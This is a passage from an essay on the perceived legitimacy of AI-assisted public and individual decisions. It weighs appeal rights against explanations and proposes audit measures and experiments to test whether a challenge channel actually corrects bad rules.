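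A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests how strong this result is. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points made people 28.5 points more likely to choose a system, or about 1.4 points for each percentage point cut. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would save 5 in 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 in 100 at a 30% error rate, so its value should rise from about 7 points to about 21. The rise would stay below three points only if people believed that an appeal corrects no more than about one error in ten. At a 20% error rate, correcting that few errors would make an appeal worth about three points, but people valued the right of appeal at 15.6.

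So either applicants want an appeal mostly for other reasons, or they did not think about the choice in this way. The second is quite plausible, because somebody who compares two lists of six features eight times in a row may just count the good ones without working out how one affects another. Wang and colleagues also raise the possibilities that applicants trust an appeal less as errors increase, or that they take the offer of one as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than its stated rate.

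### Losing a vote on a policy

A decision about a loan or a job concerns one person. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the valley's situation, because it deals with policies and with people who lose the vote. The researchers asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then showed each of them a result that went against their vote.

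Some participants first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Some saw a chart of other participants, arranged by their likely support for the proposal, and could listen to recordings of their experiences. Everyone else just voted and saw the result.

Among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the chart trusted the decision more than about three quarters of those who did not. The chart hardly changed their views of the policies. The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but did not significantly raise trust. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect on trust, to about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people who had put more into the process may have reacted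 more strongly when it went against them. People in a valley who spend a year preparing their case could therefore find it harder to accept losing than if they had never been asked.

None of the participants could appeal, although some asked for ways to revise the proposals or for a sentence or two about why one had failed. Two survey experiments also studied public decisions, using short written scenarios in which nobody actually challenges a decision. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) examined how the type of decision, the procedures around it, the data and the errors affect the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic policy decisions. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) varied how much humans took part in decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. So none of these experiments tested whether people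 accept a general policy more when they have a working way to challenge it.

### Whether good reasons are enough

If a hearing mainly shows respect, a government might show the same respect more easily by explaining itself well. *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) argues that justifications could be enough to make people see decisions as legitimate, without opening the whole process to the public. Officials would give their reasons for the goals they set, the way they built the system and the decisions it makes, but keep their discussions and the code largely private.

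De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue mostly from the problems with full transparency. Officials who are being watched avoid asking "stupid" questions and changing their minds. The public cannot find what matters in a mass of code and data, and may suspect that the real code is somewhere else. People can also be disappointed when they see how untidy decision-making is. A short justification avoids these problems, though officials may invent one after deciding. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht answer that officials who expect to explain themselves in public will think harder beforehand.

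They admit that their analysis rests on many assumptions and guesses. It is also less of an alternative to appeals than it first appears, because they mainly oppose the demand to see everything and still assume that people can hold somebody to account. In their example, a bank customer who thinks a refusal is unfair can take her case to a clerk, who starts an appeal.

In the loan experiment, explanations improved ratings of the information and appeals improved ratings of the procedure, which gives some reason to think that they serve different purposes. A one-point rise in the procedure's rating went with a rise of 0.87 points in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for the information. The test is imperfect because the bank explained how it weighed income and credit history, but not why that weighting was right. A good justification might do better, but it would not let Kim do anything about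 a wrong refusal.

Abiri thinks that even a good appeal is not enough. In his account, three things make people recognise AI-backed power as rightful, and they support each other. Institutions that the public already regards as its own, such as a legislature or an agency that consults openly, should make the rules. Reasons should come in a form people know how to use, with a plain-language rulebook and a log of changes. People should also have access to a credible review by an impartial body that can correct decisions.

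His example of a second look without public authorship is the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. He thinks such a body can make a company's moderation of speech more acceptable but cannot justify the company having that power at all. This fits the complaints in Vaccaro's experiment, where people used their appeals to question the whole enterprise. It also fits the valley, where even a perfect tribunal would leave residents asking who decided that one euro of damage should count the same everywhere. An elected basin council that had debated the matter in public would give them an answer.

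The theory is plausible, but Abiri assembles it from political theory and studies of other institutions. Nobody has shown that the three elements together produce more acceptance than the best one of them alone. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the theory. Participants consulted about AI in public services wanted three things that a bare right of appeal doesn't provide: help understanding a decision, help contesting it, and the right people taking responsibility.

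### Why acceptance does not prove legitimacy

In Fulay's experiment, the researchers fixed the result in advance and selected the people on the chart so that their average support would match it. Participants who wanted a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed one, and opponents saw a crowd in favour. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it means the chart raised people's trust in a decision that did not depend on anyone's vote.

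A water authority could get a similar effect without lying if it listened patiently at hearings and published moving accounts of life downstream but left the rule unchanged. Judging by Lind's and Fulay's experiments, some residents would probably accept the rule more readily, though they would have no more power over it than before.

People may also go along with a decision they do not believe in. Wang's job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply to employers who use it at 3.24, and 7.8% of them doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply. They needed jobs, so their intention to apply is not clear evidence that they accepted AI hiring. A lack of complaints or lawsuits from the valley would be just as hard to interpret, because nobody there can switch to another river.

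Perceived legitimacy is still worth having, because governments without it rely on force. But anyone evaluating an appeal channel needs measures that a polite but useless channel would fail.

### Measures that a placating channel would fail

Two hypothetical tribunals each hear 500 appeals against an agency's decisions about individuals. For each tribunal, independent auditors re-decide a random 100 of its cases without knowing how the tribunal ruled, and find that the agency got 20 wrong. That suggests the agency got about 100 of each tribunal's 500 cases wrong.

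| | Tribunal A | Tribunal B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals heard | 500 | 500 |
| Decisions reversed | 25 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions, estimated from the audit | 100 | 100 |
| Losing appellants who call the hearing fair | 80% | 55% |

Tribunal A would do better in a satisfaction survey, even though it missed about three quarters of the errors in the cases it heard. Because the auditors looked at only 100 cases, the true number of errors could be between about 65 and 145, but tribunal A would have missed more than half even at the low end. The reversal rate alone would not have revealed this, because a rate of 5% would be excellent if the agency were wrong in only 5% of the cases.

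The survey should also use the auditors' findings to report separately on people who deserved to lose and people who lost but should have won. If the second group is just as content as the first, the hearing is making people content with wrong decisions.

Another measure is whether successful challenges change the rules. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any amendments to the rules that followed. A register for Australia's robo-debt agency would have shown many defeats and no amendments. An agency could still make amendments that change only the wording, so the auditors should check whether later decisions improved.

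The register should also show who uses the channel. Raw appeal rates are a poor guide because some groups may have less reason to appeal, as in Cook County. It is better to compare how often each group challenges decisions that auditors find wrong, including decisions nobody appealed. If people challenged 40 out of 100 such decisions in a rich district and 10 out of 100 in a poor one, the channel is failing the poor district, even if those who do appeal are treated politely.

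Abiri adds conditions that an outsider can check without waiting for results. The body under challenge must not choose which cases the forum hears. Reviewers must have access to the record, including material about the model when the case depends on it. Deadlines should be short and public, and an authority should not win by failing to answer.

A general policy needs a different test, because nobody can compute a reversal rate from a single hearing. The forum could hear practice cases. Engineers would write 20 release rules for invented basins and plant a serious fault in ten of them, such as an overlooked alternative that would spare one town at little cost. Advocates would then argue for the people each rule harms. They would have the same budget, deadline and access as real challengers, because the test has to cover how challengers prepare a case as well as how the judges decide it. Changing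 eight of the faulty rules and one of the sound ones would show that the forum can tell them apart, while changing four of each would suggest that it can't.

### An experiment on challenges to a policy

No study has yet established whether a right to challenge a policy can substitute for understanding the analysis behind it. An experiment could test this with groups of ten people playing for real money. In each group, an AI-designed rule would protect five people from losses and impose extra losses on the other five. The rule would be sound in half of the groups. In the other half, a different rule would have spared the losers their extra losses at almost no cost to anyone, but only the researchers would know this.

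The groups would differ in two other ways. Some would receive a full explanation of how the system derived the rule, and others would not. Some would have no way to respond, some could send comments that officials would answer but could not act on, and some could appeal to an independent panel that could rerun the analysis and replace the rule. The researchers should tell those who can comment that their comments will have no effect. Lind's results for late speakers suggest that people may value commenting anyway.

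After the hearing, the losers would say how far they accepted the outcome and choose whether to pay a voluntary contribution to the group, since paying is better evidence of acceptance than saying so. The researchers would also record how many bad rules each channel replaced and how many good ones it wrongly discarded. At the end, they would tell everyone the truth about their rule and ask again.

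The experiment would mainly test whether acceptance depends more on the quality of the rule under one channel than under another. If answers within a group are correlated at 0.05, the researchers would need about 500 groups, or 5,000 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That is more than two and a half times Wang's sample, and the participants would have to be online together.

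If comments without effect raised acceptance of bad rules as much as real appeals did, no government could cite acceptance as proof that its channel works. If real appeals replaced bad rules and raised acceptance equally with and without the explanation, contestability could substitute for comprehension, at least in gaining acceptance. If appeals helped only the groups that had the explanation, people would need both the appeal and the explanation.

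A game that lasts an afternoon cannot reproduce ten years of living below a dam. Cities could run a longer test when they adopt AI-designed bus timetables, which affect whole neighbourhoods and produce results within weeks. They would choose by lottery which neighbourhoods get a funded right to challenge the timetable in the first year and which get it in the second. Researchers could then compare acceptance, changes to the timetable, and how much people without cars use the right, since they have the most to lose from a bad timetable.
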